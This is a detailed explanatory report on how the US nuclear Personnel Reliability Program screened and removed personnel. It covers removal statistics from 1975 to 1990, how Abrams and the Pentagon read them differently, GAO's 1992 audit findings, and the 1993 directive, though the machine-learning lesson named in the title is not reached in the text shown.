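# How the US nuclear Personnel Reliability Program was run in practice: audit findings, the 2015 simplification, and the lesson for certifying machine-learning components

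## What the Personnel Reliability Program is and who checks it

The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is the US Defense Department program that screens people before they may work with nuclear weapons or the systems that command and control them, and keeps evaluating them for as long as they hold the job. It has covered submarine captains, missile crews, bomber pilots, weapon technicians and many guards, along with some civilians and contractors. A single certifying official, usually the unit's commander, decides whether to certify each person, using information from investigators, clinicians, clerks and colleagues.

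### Purpose and coverage

The program dates from the early 1960s. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a letter from Congress's investigative agency to the Secretary of Defense, described it as one of several programs for keeping nuclear weapons safe. Locks and fences keep outsiders away from a weapon but do little to stop someone who has the key and a reason to be there, and some Cold War posts had little else to prevent misuse. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams (1986) pointed out that the Navy's submarine missiles had no permissive action links, the electronic locks that open only with a code from higher authority. Preventing an unauthorized launch at sea therefore depended on the soundness of the captain and crew.

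The department has worded the aim differently over the years. The 1981 directive, as Abrams quotes it, lists things that must not happen to a weapon, including loss, theft, sabotage, unauthorized use and accidental damage. In the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (1993), the aim is the highest possible standard of individual reliability. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the source for most of what follows (as amended to 2022), adds protection from insider threats. These wordings cover people who mean harm and people who make a mistake while drunk, exhausted or despondent. Abrams considered ordinary impairment far more important than a serviceman running amok.

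The program screens people before they start and continues to evaluate them afterward, because initial screening alone is not enough. Abrams cites a 1963 paper by Christy and Rasmussen, who observed that the Navy's most dangerous situations had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they began sensitive duties.

The Personnel Reliability Program covered 119,625 people in 1975 and 66,510 in 1990, according to Abrams (1991), *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*. Abrams attributes the fall to fewer weapons, fewer storage sites and more automated security. The Air Force had 12,000 airmen in the program in 2012, according to an internal Air Force assessment reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

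### Critical and controlled positions

Many people on a nuclear base, such as cooks and clerks without access to weapons, need no certification. The department sorts everyone else by what they would be in a position to do, relying mainly on its definitions of access and technical knowledge. Access means the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, a critical component or control material. A visitor watched by certified people who could spot a wrong move does not have access. Technical knowledge means knowing enough to deliberately do something to a weapon that could escape normal monitoring and cause, for example, an unauthorized arming or detonation.

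A person in a critical position has both access and technical knowledge, can directly or indirectly cause a weapon's launch or use, or has charge of codes and authentication devices. Missile crew members and missile submarine commanders hold critical positions. A person in a controlled position has access without technical knowledge (such as a crane operator who moves weapons), controls entry to weapon areas, or serves as an armed guard. Certifying officials also hold PRP positions, in the highest category found in their unit, so the reviewing official one level above must first screen and certify them.

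Guards are a partial exception because the 2015 manual lets each service write a separate reliability standard for them, provided it contains the essential elements of reliability assurance listed in another department instruction. Since 2016, the Air Force has used its Arming and Use of Force standard, which governs who may carry a weapon on duty, instead of PRP for its nuclear security forces.

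### From arrival to certification

Suppose an airman joins a munitions squadron to replace limited-life components in nuclear weapons. The job gives her access and technical knowledge, so the position is critical. Her first contact will probably be the PRP monitor, a sergeant or a civilian of similar grade who runs the program's paperwork. GAO described the monitor as the link to the hospital, the mental health and substance abuse clinics and the personnel office, so that the certifying official depends on the monitor for complete and timely information.

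Her security investigation comes first. She must be eligible for a Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation that closed favorably within the past five years. A controlled position would require only Secret. A break in service of more than 24 months requires a new investigation. If the squadron cannot wait, the certifying official may grant an interim certification based on an older or lower clearance, provided the new investigation is under way and every other step is complete. Her entry badge is then marked to show the interim status, and she may not form a two-person team with anyone else whose certification is interim.

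The certifying official next reads her personnel file in detail, along with any other official records and local information about her conduct. The Department of Defense's older rules, the *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Regulation* (2006), listed what to look for: acceptance of responsibility, sound judgment, effective performance, and an ability to adjust when working conditions change.

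The competent medical authority, the clinician who advises the certifying official, reviews the candidate's health records. Other medical staff with special training may do this instead, but they must refer anything questionable upward. The clinician examines the candidate only if the records are inadequate, and adds a mental health consultation when there are grounds for one. Abrams listed several stricter measures that the services had not adopted by 1991, including a physician's examination for every candidate, standardized psychological testing and an interview to assess emotional stability.

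Under the 2006 regulation, the clinician passed on all "potentially disqualifying information", the formal term for anything that might cast doubt on a person's ability or reliability, before anyone had judged whether it did. Under the 2015 manual, the clinician alone decides which medical facts bear on suitability and passes on only those.

Then the certifying official interviews the candidate in person. The interview may not be part of a routine briefing for newcomers. They discuss the importance of the job, the standards, and the candidate's duty to report problems in herself and others. The candidate is also subject to drug testing and must show the potential to become technically proficient.

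Finally, the certifying official decides whether she has the required qualities, which are broad ones such as dependability, emotional stability, personal integrity and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. In 2006 the test was "no reasonable doubt" of her reliability. In the 2015 manual it is "an overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, with guidance under headings such as finances, criminal conduct and alcohol. Each heading lists worrying signs and mitigating ones. For instance, a history of unpaid debts counts against her, while a layoff she could not have prevented, or an honest effort to repay, counts in her favor.

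Disqualification is mandatory on a few grounds, including any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks, drug trafficking, a diagnosis of severe substance use disorder and the loss of a security clearance. The list also includes the certifying official's own loss of confidence in the person, which is odd because that is entirely a matter of judgment.

### Continuing evaluation

After certification, a person is observed for as long as the assignment lasts. The certifying official must watch each certified person's behavior and performance frequently and consistently, on and off duty. "Certifying officials, who are normally commanders, constantly assess their folks," Colonel Zannis Pappas, an Air Force career field manager, told Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014). No commander can see everything, so most of the watching falls to others. Supervisors report what they notice, and peers must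 report behavior in one another that might affect reliability. Certified people must also report such behavior in themselves. In its 2006 regulation, the department described this self-reporting as a duty 24 hours a day, seven days a week, and added that failing to do it could cast doubt on a person's reliability.

Medical care is the most regular source of new information about an airman's fitness for nuclear duty. If an airman starts a prescription that may impair her work, the clinician informs the certifying official, who decides whether to suspend her from nuclear duty while she takes it. The clinician does not always give the reason. For example, when a victim of sexual assault has chosen a confidential report, the clinician may advise a suspension without revealing the assault, and the certifying official then acts on the advice without knowing the reason for it.

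Investigators repeat the security investigation every five years. For people whose normal duties prevent daily observation, such as some reservists, the certifying official must compensate with extra interviews, record checks, drug tests or calls to a civilian employer.

### Suspension, decertification and disqualification

Disqualification bars a candidate from the program before certification. Suspension and decertification apply to people already in the program. Suspension temporarily removes someone from nuclear duty without withdrawing their certification, while decertification withdraws it. GAO noted that denial or revocation is not a punishment and is separate from any disciplinary measures.

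The rules changed in 2015, and older documents make little sense without the older vocabulary.

| Action | 2006 regulation | 2015 manual |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Only when reliability is not in question; 30 days, extendable to 120 | No such condition; up to 3 months, extendable to a year |
| Temporary decertification | For information that could affect reliability where suspension does not fit; normally up to 270 days, at most 365 | Abolished |
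| Permanent decertification | For a person who no longer meets the standards; the reviewing official must approve, and it stays on record | Survives as plain "decertification", with the same review |
| Disqualification | Before certification | Before certification |

Before 2015, a commander with an open question about someone often had to choose between a suspension, which implied that the person was still reliable, and a temporary decertification, which implied doubt. Since then, suspension alone has covered both situations. The 2015 simplification also removed the formal definition of "potentially disqualifying information", although the phrase is still useful for information that nobody has yet evaluated. A person who has lost certification can regain it if the cause no longer exists, but only after a new screening and with approval from the head of the service or agency, or a delegate.

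The military services issue their own manuals under the Defense Department's. The latest Air Force manual, *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), keeps the familiar name in its title, but its statement of purpose, which Inside Defense quoted, uses "Personnel Reliability Assurance Program".

### Who examines the program

Several bodies check whether all this works, and they do not see the same things.

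Inspectors from the military services review PRP during nuclear surety inspections, the periodic inspections of a nuclear unit's safety, security and reliability procedures. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon agency, oversees those inspections on behalf of the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and makes its own assessment visits. Under the 2006 regulation, PRP inspectors were to evaluate the program for compliance. Inspectors with the right training could read only the parts of medical records that were relevant to a person's place in the program, and they had to refer questionable entries to the clinician. An inspector can tell from such files whether the unit carried out and recorded each step, but it is much harder to tell whether the commander judged the person well.

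GAO works for Congress and can combine several methods. For the 1992 letter, its staff interviewed commanders, certifying officials, medical personnel and monitors at four sites, and reviewed randomly selected personnel and medical folders at three of them. They also read summaries of earlier inspections and program-wide records of why people had lost certification. This evidence came from very few places and included only a little about outcomes. The Defense Department's inspector general, an independent office inside the department, also uses both documents and interviews, and can examine one question across all the services.

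The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts, advises the Department of Defense. It learns about PRP mainly from briefings, visits and conversations, as do the panels that a Secretary of Defense appoints after something has gone wrong, such as the two in 2014. A missile crew may tell panel members things that are not in any file, but such testimony is hard to count and hard for a reader to check.

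Outcomes are the hardest thing for any of these bodies to observe. Each service reports its certifications and decertifications to the Pentagon every year, with reasons, but those figures don't show whether the commanders' decisions were right. Direct evidence comes mostly from investigations after a death or a crime.

### The two errors

A certifying official can err by keeping an unfit person or by removing a fit one. The first error can occur even when the paperwork is in order, as the case of Tommy Harold Metcalf suggests. Metcalf, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska*, held a critical position and would have helped carry out any order to fire its missiles. In July 1989 he suffocated an elderly couple in their home. Abrams reports that the Navy then reviewed his records and was said to have found no problem with the screening.

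A unit that removes a fit person loses a trained specialist it may struggle to replace. Abrams observed that commanders who enforced the drug rules strictly risked losing people they needed, and quoted Christy and Rasmussen on short-staffed commanders who kept men they knew to be unstable. Removing fit people probably also discourages others from disclosing problems, which the program depends on them to do. A technician who expects to lose her post over a prescription has a reason not to mention it.

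With the same information, a commander who sets a stricter threshold will generally keep fewer unfit people but remove more fit ones. Only better information about the person reduces both errors. An unfit person who stays may eventually draw attention through an arrest or an accident, but when a fit person is removed, nobody finds out how she would have done.

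## How many people were removed, and what the counts can show

The Pentagon counts how many people lose their certification each year. In the 1980s the program's main critic and its defenders drew opposite conclusions from that number.

### The series from 1975 to 1990

Commanders permanently decertified 66,133 people between 1975 and 1990. Abrams compiled the yearly figures from the Defense Department's annual reports on the program. He began the series in his 1986 study and extended it in 1991.

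| Year | Permanently decertified | People in the program | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 5,128 | 119,625 | 4.3% |
| 1976 | 4,966 | 115,855 | 4.3% |
| 1977 | 4,973 | 118,988 | 4.2% |
| 1978 | 5,797 | 116,253 | 5.0% |
| 1979 | 5,712 | 119,198 | 4.8% |
| 1980 | 5,327 | 114,028 | 4.7% |
| 1981 | 5,235 | 109,025 | 4.8% |
| 1982 | 5,210 | 105,288 | 4.9% |
| 1983 | 5,085 | 104,772 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 3,766 | 103,832 | 3.6% |
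| 1985 | 3,293 | 101,598 | 3.2% |
| 1986 | 2,531 | 97,693 | 2.6% |
| 1987 | 2,524 | 94,321 | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 2,294 | 82,736 | 2.8% |
| 1989 | 2,392 | 76,588 | 3.1% |
| 1990 | 1,900 | 66,510 | 2.9% |

The annual removal rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.0 percent until 1983, dropped to 2.6 percent within three years and then remained near 3 percent. Over the whole period, enrollment fell by 44 percent and annual removals fell by 63 percent.

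*Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the President from the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, gives the same 2,294 removals for 1988 and describes them as permanent decertifications resulting from continuing evaluation. The series therefore seems to leave out suspensions, temporary decertifications and candidates who failed the initial screening. GAO's figures from 1992 are consistent with the series. GAO put the program at about 66,500 people in 1990 and permanent decertifications at under 4 percent a year, or fewer than about 2,660 people. The Pentagon counted 1,900 for 1990.

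An annual rate understates a person's chance of removal over a whole assignment. From 1975 to 1984 the program averaged about 112,000 people, and about 5,100 a year lost their certification. Abrams multiplied that annual rate by assumed lengths of service to get 9 percent for two years and 18 percent for four. The four-year figure is slightly high because a person who has been removed cannot be removed again. Compounding the annual rate gives about 17 percent.

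The public series stops in 1990. *Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) still relied on it to estimate that more than 1,200 people a year had been removed from nuclear duties for drug abuse. Annual reports to the Pentagon continued under later Department of Defense and Department of the Navy rules, but no annual totals for later years have been found.

### The recorded reasons

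The Pentagon sorted removals under six headings, which Abrams added up for the whole period.

| Recorded reason | Removals, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30.0% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20.3% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16.1% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation | 10,132 | 15.3% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10.5% |
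| Negligence | 5,146 | 7.8% |

(Abrams's printed total is 66,503, apparently a slip, since the reasons and the yearly counts both add up to 66,133.)

The counts under these headings are hard to interpret. Abrams's figures for poor attitude begin in 1978, when the overall rate rose from 4.2 to 5.0 percent and the Pentagon replaced its "disqualification report" with a "status report". This may be a coincidence, but a new heading on the form could have raised the count without any change in the people. The heading for traits covers both physical and mental conditions, so a technician with a heart problem and one with paranoid delusions could both fall under it.

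Different officials may also have sorted the same cases differently. The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy attributed nearly 17 percent of the 1988 removals to drugs and alcohol, and over 65 percent to physical disqualifications or unsuitable patterns of behavior. But subtracting Abrams's totals for 1975–1984 from those for 1975–1990 gives drugs and alcohol roughly a third of removals in 1985–1990. Drug and alcohol removals may have been unusually low in 1988, which might explain part of the gap. Some units may also have filed drug offenses under court-martial or attitude.

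### Two readings of the same numbers

A September 24 news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) reported Abrams's finding that the government had been removing about 5,000 people a year from nuclear weapons jobs. This matches his average for 1975 to 1984, although the annual count had fallen to 3,766 by 1984. Abrams assumed that thousands of people with similar problems were on duty at any given time. A Defense Department spokesman replied that the military was satisfied with its program.

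Abrams argued in the 1986 study that a large number of removals meant the screening let many unfit people through, because everyone whom commanders decertified had earlier passed it. He also suspected that those who later lost certification were "only the most blatantly unstable or unlucky".

He cited cases to support this. In 1982, congressional investigators described an Army missile battalion in which a husband and wife sold marijuana and named 125 other members of the unit as users. Twenty-three of the 125 were in the PRP and stayed in it because nobody had hard evidence against them. For three months, a company commander at another Army missile site ignored a subordinate's request for a drug detection program, knowing that he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost. In 1969, an Air Force major testified that he had kept three guards on nuclear duty, though he knew they had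 dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of men. The spy John Walker, who began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1968, had been in the program as a communications specialist on a Polaris submarine.

More cases occurred at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State after 1986. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower there. For weeks he had talked of killing himself and had claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam. He would have lost his certification if anyone had reported this, according to Abrams.

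Cases like these are good evidence that the program missed some people and that some commanders knowingly kept others. But such cases come to light through crimes, deaths and special investigations, so nobody can tell from them how many more there were.

Abrams also argues, less convincingly, that the program compared poorly with the US Army in Europe, which screened its people more loosely. Drugs and alcohol accounted for 42 percent of PRP removals from 1975 to 1984, but only 27.5 percent of that Army's discharges. These shares don't show which group used more drugs, because they also depend on how many people were removed for other reasons. An army that discharges many people for poor performance can have a smaller share of drug discharges even if its soldiers use more drugs.

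The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy gave the fullest official interpretation of the counts in their report for 1988. They noted that the removal rate had fallen from nearly 5 percent in 1982 and had stayed below 3 percent for four years (Abrams's series has 3.2 percent for the first of those four years). They credited drug testing and the high quality of recruits. They also reported a civilian contractor's initial findings that the program was effective, and said that inspections and oversight visits supported this. The departments were assessing their own program, and they did not estimate how many unreliable people it had missed.

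By 1991, the two sides agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Abrams considered whether the rate was falling because monitoring had grown lax, and found no evidence of this. He thought the main cause was drug testing, along with the "zero tolerance" policy the military had adopted in 1981. Even so, he concluded from the 1990 count that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

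That conclusion doesn't follow, because 1,900 is the number of people who left during a year. The number of unfit people on duty at any one time depends on how long each had been unfit before removal. If each spent six months on duty between becoming unfit and losing certification, about 950 would be on duty on an average day. If each spent two years, there would be 3,800. Both figures leave out people who were never caught, and they include people who left for a physical illness or a single act of negligence, who should not count as unstable. Abrams may well have been right that the true number was large, but it can't be established from the count of removals.

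### What a removal rate measures

A removal rate combines how many unfit people a unit has, how many of them the commander finds, and how many fit people the commander removes by mistake. Let *p* be the share of people who are unfit, *d* the share of unfit people whom the commander detects and removes, and *f* the share of fit people whom the commander removes. The removal rate *r* is then

*r* = *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

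Very different programs can produce the same rate. Take three imaginary units of 1,000 people each:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit people | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Unfit people removed | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Fit people removed | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Removal rate | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Unfit people who stay | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Abrams's reading would be correct for unit A, where 20 unfit people still work with nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's would be correct for unit B, where no unfit people remain. Unit C has none left either, but its commander removed 20 good technicians to achieve this. An outsider who saw only the published rate could not tell which unit was which.

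The counts also depend on the standard for deciding who is unfit. Under the rules Abrams described in 1986, isolated or experimental marijuana use did not automatically disqualify a person, and the certifying official had to judge how it affected that person's reliability. A strict official and a lenient one could therefore report different rates for identical groups of people. Officials had room to differ in practice, since GAO found that people with drunk-driving convictions or earlier drug use had been certified with no recorded reason for the decision.

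A change in the rate over time is no easier to interpret, because several of these quantities can change at the same time. Under the 1981 policy, for example, urine tests let commanders catch more drug users, and zero tolerance made them stricter with those they caught. Both effects would raise the removal rate. But the tests also deterred drug use, which would lower the rate, probably after a delay. The rate was flat until 1983 and then fell steeply, roughly as one would expect if deterrence eventually outweighed the other two effects.

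The fall in removals for drug abuse probably does reflect fewer problems, since surveys also showed a decline in drug use. In 1980, nearly 40 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 said they had used drugs in the previous 30 days, compared with about 14 percent in 1985. However, the surveys covered the whole military and relied on people to admit their drug use.

Abrams found that removals for alcohol abuse, unlike those for drugs, had risen, both in number and as a share of all removals. Yet average drinking in the military fell by about 35 percent between 1980 and 1988, and the rate of alcohol dependence stayed roughly constant. The most natural explanation is that commanders had become stricter about drinking or better informed about it. If so, the alcohol count rose although the underlying problem did not, and adding it to the falling count for drugs produces a total that is hard to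 interpret.

### Sorting removals by cause

Some removals are unrelated to reliability. The Energy Department, which builds the weapons, ran its own Personnel Security Assurance Program for employees with direct access to large quantities of weapons-grade material, unescorted access to the control areas of production reactors, or the ability to do unacceptable damage to national security. These employees went through more intensive and frequent reviews than other clearance holders.

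The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) examines removals from the Energy Department's program between 1992 and 2000. In most years, fewer than 5 percent of removals resulted from conduct that raised doubts about an employee's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the others had administrative causes, such as retirement, late paperwork or the reclassification of a position. The 5 percent figure cannot be compared with the PRP's rate, because it is a share of removals and the PRP's rate is a share of everyone enrolled.

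Treating all 100 as evidence of unstable employees would overstate the problem at least twentyfold, and treating them as evidence of vigilant screening would likewise overstate how vigilant the screening was. The PRP series is better in this respect because none of its six headings covers retirements or late forms. It still mixes illness with misconduct, and Abrams's figure of 1,900 unstable people includes both.

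Even a breakdown by cause would not show how much checking was done. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power plants, publishes the number of people tested under its fitness-for-duty rules, by type of test. In 1990, for example, plants tested 122,491 people before giving them access. Readers can use these figures to check whether a fall in offenders merely followed a fall in testing. Abrams's PRP tables include no comparable figures for urine tests, interviews or record checks.

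The most useful number would be an estimate of how many unfit people the program had missed. Clinicians and investigators who did not know the earlier decisions could produce it by re-examining a random sample of people who were still certified. A similar check on people who had lost certification would give an estimate of how many fit people the program had removed. In 1986, Abrams knew of no independent evaluation of the program's effectiveness and could not tell whether the military had ever carried one out.

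## 1989 to 1993: auditors find vague criteria and undocumented decisions

Between November 1990 and February 1992, GAO reviewed how commanders decided whom to certify under the Personnel Reliability Program and what they recorded about each decision. GAO did not try to estimate how many unfit people the program had missed, so the dispute between Abrams and the Pentagon remained unresolved.

GAO auditors visited four installations, covering all the services, and then took their concerns to the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Officials there replied that they were already rewriting the program's governing directive, which dated from December 1985, so GAO did no further field work. In a letter of May 15, 1992, GAO described the problems it had seen and the fixes in the department's draft. The department issued the final directive a year later, with some of the fixes weakened.

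### The 1989 contractor study

A contractor had identified most of the same problems in 1989. GAO does not name the contractor, and its letter is the only known account of the study. The contractor found that the people who ran the program day to day had little formal training and mostly learned on the job. It recommended a standard course in PRP administrative procedures for all program managers and a background investigation, including an interview, for every member of the program, with periodic reinvestigations.

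The study may be the one whose favorable initial findings the Defense and Energy departments cited in their report for 1988. If so, the contractor thought the program worked but still found several things to fix.

### Training for monitors

At some of the four sites, PRP monitors had no access to formal training. A monitor who doesn't recognize that a clinic's note matters may not pass it on to the certifying official, who then decides without it.

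Training practices varied widely. One site held monthly training sessions and quarterly meetings on PRP that senior officials attended. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, required its base monitors to ensure that unit commanders and other monitors were trained. Its medical and dental staff had to take a refresher course twice a year on current procedures and any discrepancies that inspectors had noted.

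GAO did not report how many sites lacked training, or whether untrained monitors passed on less information. It argued for training mainly on the grounds that the monitor's job is important.

### Decisions without recorded reasons

The 1985 directive required certifying officials to judge whether a person's past behavior had made them less reliable, but gave little guidance on how recent or serious the behavior had to be. One commander might accept a candidate with a six-year-old drunk-driving conviction and a clean record since, while another might reject the same candidate, and both could defend their decision under the directive. Commanders had also gained discretion in the late 1980s. Abrams noted that they could now disqualify someone for aberrant behavior without the clinician's confirmation that earlier rules had required.

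To see how commanders had used this discretion, the auditors reviewed a random sample of personnel and medical folders at three of the sites. Commanders had certified some people despite convictions for driving while intoxicated or admitted drug use before joining the military. GAO gave numbers for only one site, where 6 of the 54 personnel records reviewed showed drug use before service. Five of those six people had identified the drug as marijuana.

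The sixth person's personnel records showed illegal drug use but not which drug, how often the person had used it or for how long. According to the medical file, the person had admitted in two interviews, in April 1989 and May 1990, to using marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school, between 1979 and 1981.

The folders did not record why the certifying officials had decided that these histories were not serious enough to disqualify anyone. In the sixth case, the commander may have known everything and reasonably concluded that a teenager's marijuana use had little bearing on the person's reliability several years later. Or the commander may have read only the personnel file and never learned how often the person had used the drug, or may have seen both files and given the matter no thought. The folder would look the same in all three situations, but the remedies would differ. Better communication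 with the clinic would help a commander who lacked information, but not one who wasn't paying attention.

GAO contrasted the directive with the department's guidance on ordinary security clearances. That guidance listed potentially disqualifying facts, such as a diagnosis of alcoholism, and "mitigating factors" that could make them less serious, such as completing a rehabilitation program. The department gave commanders less guidance of this kind for deciding who could handle nuclear weapons.

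### What the files can show

Six in 54 is about 11 percent. With a random sample of that size, the true share at the site could easily be anywhere from about 5 to 22 percent. The figure also can't be extended to the rest of the program, because it comes from a single installation and GAO did not choose its sites to be representative.

The files are good evidence that commanders did not always record their reasons, but they are no evidence that the decisions were wrong. The rules of the time left minor marijuana use to the commander's judgment, so all six certifications may have been sound. To find out, somebody would have had to reconsider each case with full information or follow these people's later conduct.

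The auditors also could not tell whether commanders treated similar people alike, because they sampled only people in the program. Checking this would have required the files of rejected candidates as well, to see whether some had equally minor histories. Even that comparison would have been hard to interpret without a record of the commanders' reasons.

Failing to record reasons is still a serious weakness in a program that depends on judgment. Without them, a new commander cannot tell whether the previous one weighed an old conviction or overlooked it. Written reasons would also show a clinician or supervisor who later noticed heavy drinking what the commander had already taken into account.

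### Gaps between investigations

The services also differed in how often they repeated security investigations. The Army required a new one every five years for soldiers and civilians in critical positions. The Air Force required reinvestigation only for military personnel in critical positions, and the Navy did not require it. A sailor who stayed in the program continuously could serve for many years without a second investigation. According to GAO, where the services did not reinvestigate, they relied on the unit's continuing evaluation to notice changes in a person.

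Regular reinvestigation would catch new debts and arrests, but it would miss relevant facts that never enter an official record. Tommy Metcalf, the *Alaska* technician who killed an elderly couple in 1989, had been a prime suspect in the killing of his girlfriend before he joined the Navy, according to Sauter's *Navy eyes evaluations for nuclear clearances* (Washington Times, January 1990). He passed the background checks because the police had never arrested or charged him.

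### Warnings that peers did not pass on

The Pentagon's Assistant for Nuclear Matters told GAO that peer reports rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems, and that the 1985 directive did not require such reports. Colleagues often know things that investigators don't, so a lack of peer reports would be a weakness. He worked in the office that set PRP policy and had no obvious reason to exaggerate it, but this was one official's impression, and GAO gave no count of peer reports to support it.

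The auditors also drew on an August 1991 Navy report about three incidents involving people in the program. They described two of the incidents without naming anyone, but the details match two cases at the Bangor submarine base.

Patrick Jelly was the young Marine who shot himself in a guard tower. His fellow servicemen told investigators that they had not reported his talk of suicide and reincarnation because he was "always joking around". Sauter adds that Jelly had loaded his rifle improperly while on guard and claimed to have murdered someone. Apparently none of this reached the base's PRP officials, and he kept guarding nuclear warheads.

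Shyam David Drizpaul, 23, held a critical position as a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*. On January 15, 1990, according to Abrams, he shot and killed two fellow crew members in their living quarters. He then killed a pawnshop clerk, seriously wounded her brother, and killed himself. (GAO dated all three Navy incidents to 1989, apparently by mistake in this case.) His family disputed the official account. In The Seattle Times' *Officials Seek Motive In Shooting Rampage* (1990), an uncle said Drizpaul was not the killer, and the family's lawyer later claimed that Drizpaul had himself been murdered.

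Drizpaul's PRP supervisors did not know that he carried an unauthorized handgun, drank excessively and talked about having no problem killing anyone, although his peers did. The Navy concluded that the continuing evaluation process had clearly failed in his case. It expressed serious concern about how reluctant servicemen were to inform on one another, and recommended that PRP training stress that people must report certain types of behavior to their command.

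The peers in the two cases may have kept quiet for different reasons. Jelly's fellow servicemen took the warnings for jokes, a mistake that training could make less likely. Drizpaul's handgun was plainly against the rules, so the people who knew about it probably understood that it mattered and chose not to report it, which training would do less to change.

Like the cases Abrams collected, these two don't show how often such failures happened. They also don't show how well such talk predicts violence, because nobody knows how many other servicemen talked similarly and never harmed anyone.

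Navy officials told Sauter that the program had relatively few failures. In 1988, 436 people lost their clearances, less than 2 percent of the 25,340 the Navy had cleared. But Jelly and Drizpaul were still certified when they died, so neither would appear in a count of removals.

The deaths at Bangor led to several reviews. The base commander, Rear Admiral Raymond Jones, ordered a review of the base's PRP procedures, and Admiral Carlisle Trost, the chief of naval operations, ordered one of the Navy's entire program. Abrams doubted that these and other reviews then under way would produce fundamental changes.

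### The 1993 directive compared with the findings

The Department of Defense issued the new directive on May 25, 1993. GAO had said that the draft addressed each of its concerns and should strengthen the program if properly implemented. But the final text differed from the draft GAO had described, most importantly on marijuana, training and recording the reasons for decisions.

| Issue | Draft in 1992 | Directive in 1993 |
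|---|---|---|
| Marijuana use before service | No more than six times | "Experimental or infrequent" use may be acceptable; no number |
| Alcohol dependence | Rehabilitation, Alcoholics Anonymous or similar, and total abstention | Much the same, plus a year of aftercare |
| Recorded reasons | For all PRP determinations | For removals and some returns to duty; no general rule for favorable decisions |
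| Training of officials, monitors and clinicians | Services must ensure formal training | They "should" receive training |
| Reporting of peers | A duty; silence may count against a person | The same |
| Reinvestigation | Every five years, in critical and controlled positions | Every five years for military, civilian and contractor personnel |

The draft limit of six uses would have made a candidate like the one who had used marijuana 20 to 30 times ineligible. Under the final directive, a commander had to decide whether 20 to 30 times over about two years was "infrequent". Two commanders could easily disagree, and GAO had complained about this kind of vagueness.

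The department's reason for dropping the limit is unclear, but there are reasonable arguments against it. A candidate who had tried marijuana seven times at 16 would have failed, while one who had used it six times the year before enlisting could have passed. Candidates would usually have reported the number themselves, so a known limit would also have encouraged them to understate their use.

For other drugs, the directive replaced judgment with fixed rules. Using heroin, cocaine, LSD or amphetamines without a prescription before entering the service generally barred a person from the program, however long ago it had happened. Anyone who abused drugs while in the program lost certification immediately and permanently. The department exempted people it had already certified from removal based solely on drug use they had disclosed and officials had considered, so the new rules alone would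 not have disqualified the six people in GAO's sample.

The directive did not mention drunk driving by name. Commanders were to look for serious offenses or a pattern of contempt for the law, and "an inordinate number of traffic offenses" counted as a serious incident. The directive still set no number of years after which a conviction, for drunk driving or anything else, stopped mattering.

Among mitigating factors, the directive was most specific about recovery from alcohol problems. Someone permanently decertified for alcohol abuse could seek reinstatement after completing any prescribed inpatient treatment and a year of strict aftercare, which included complete abstention and regular attendance at Alcoholics Anonymous or a similar organization. The person also needed a psychological evaluation and a favorable prognosis from the competent medical authority. Another alcohol incident after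 reinstatement meant permanent removal.

These conditions are much easier to apply consistently than a general instruction to consider whether someone has recovered, and easier to verify from records. A commander can confirm that a technician finished a year of aftercare without judging how she would cope with stress on duty. The directive still required such a judgment, since the certifying official had to be "totally confident" that the person was capable and reliable.

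The directive gave little guidance on mitigating factors for other kinds of misconduct. It said that clear instances of youthful indiscretion were not necessarily proof of unreliability, but it didn't explain how to recognize them.

According to GAO, the draft required officials to document and keep any potentially disqualifying information and the basis for their decisions. This requirement would have addressed the auditors' main finding. Under the final directive, the certifying official had to confirm each person's eligibility in writing, and the unit had to keep the certification while the person held the job. Medical staff had to record potentially disqualifying medical information in the health record. When commanders decertified someone, they had to give that person the reasons in writing within 15 workdays.

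But no general rule required commanders to explain a favorable decision, and the amount of work involved depended largely on whether they had doubts. If a candidate admitted to using marijuana a few times and the commander had no doubts, the commander could certify the candidate and record only the result. If the commander came to doubt someone already in the program over such use, the directive required a temporary decertification, a full evaluation and a new screening. Any return to duty then required a "thorough justification" and statements from both the certifying and reviewing officials that all reasonable doubt was gone.

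Review by a senior officer was similarly one-sided. To keep standards uniform, the reviewing official had to examine every permanent decertification, but not every certification. This protected fit people from wrongful removal but did much less to catch commanders who certified too readily, even though GAO's unexplained files all concerned people whom commanders had let into the program. The services could add stricter rules, but the department's directive did not require them to.

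**Training.** The final directive said that reviewing officials, certifying officials, clinicians and monitors "should" receive initial or refresher training, but did not require it, even though GAO had emphasized the monitors' lack of training. Installations with at least 100 people in the program "should consider" appointing a monitor to run it. The directive did require the services to instruct medical services personnel in the program's purpose and their duty to report.

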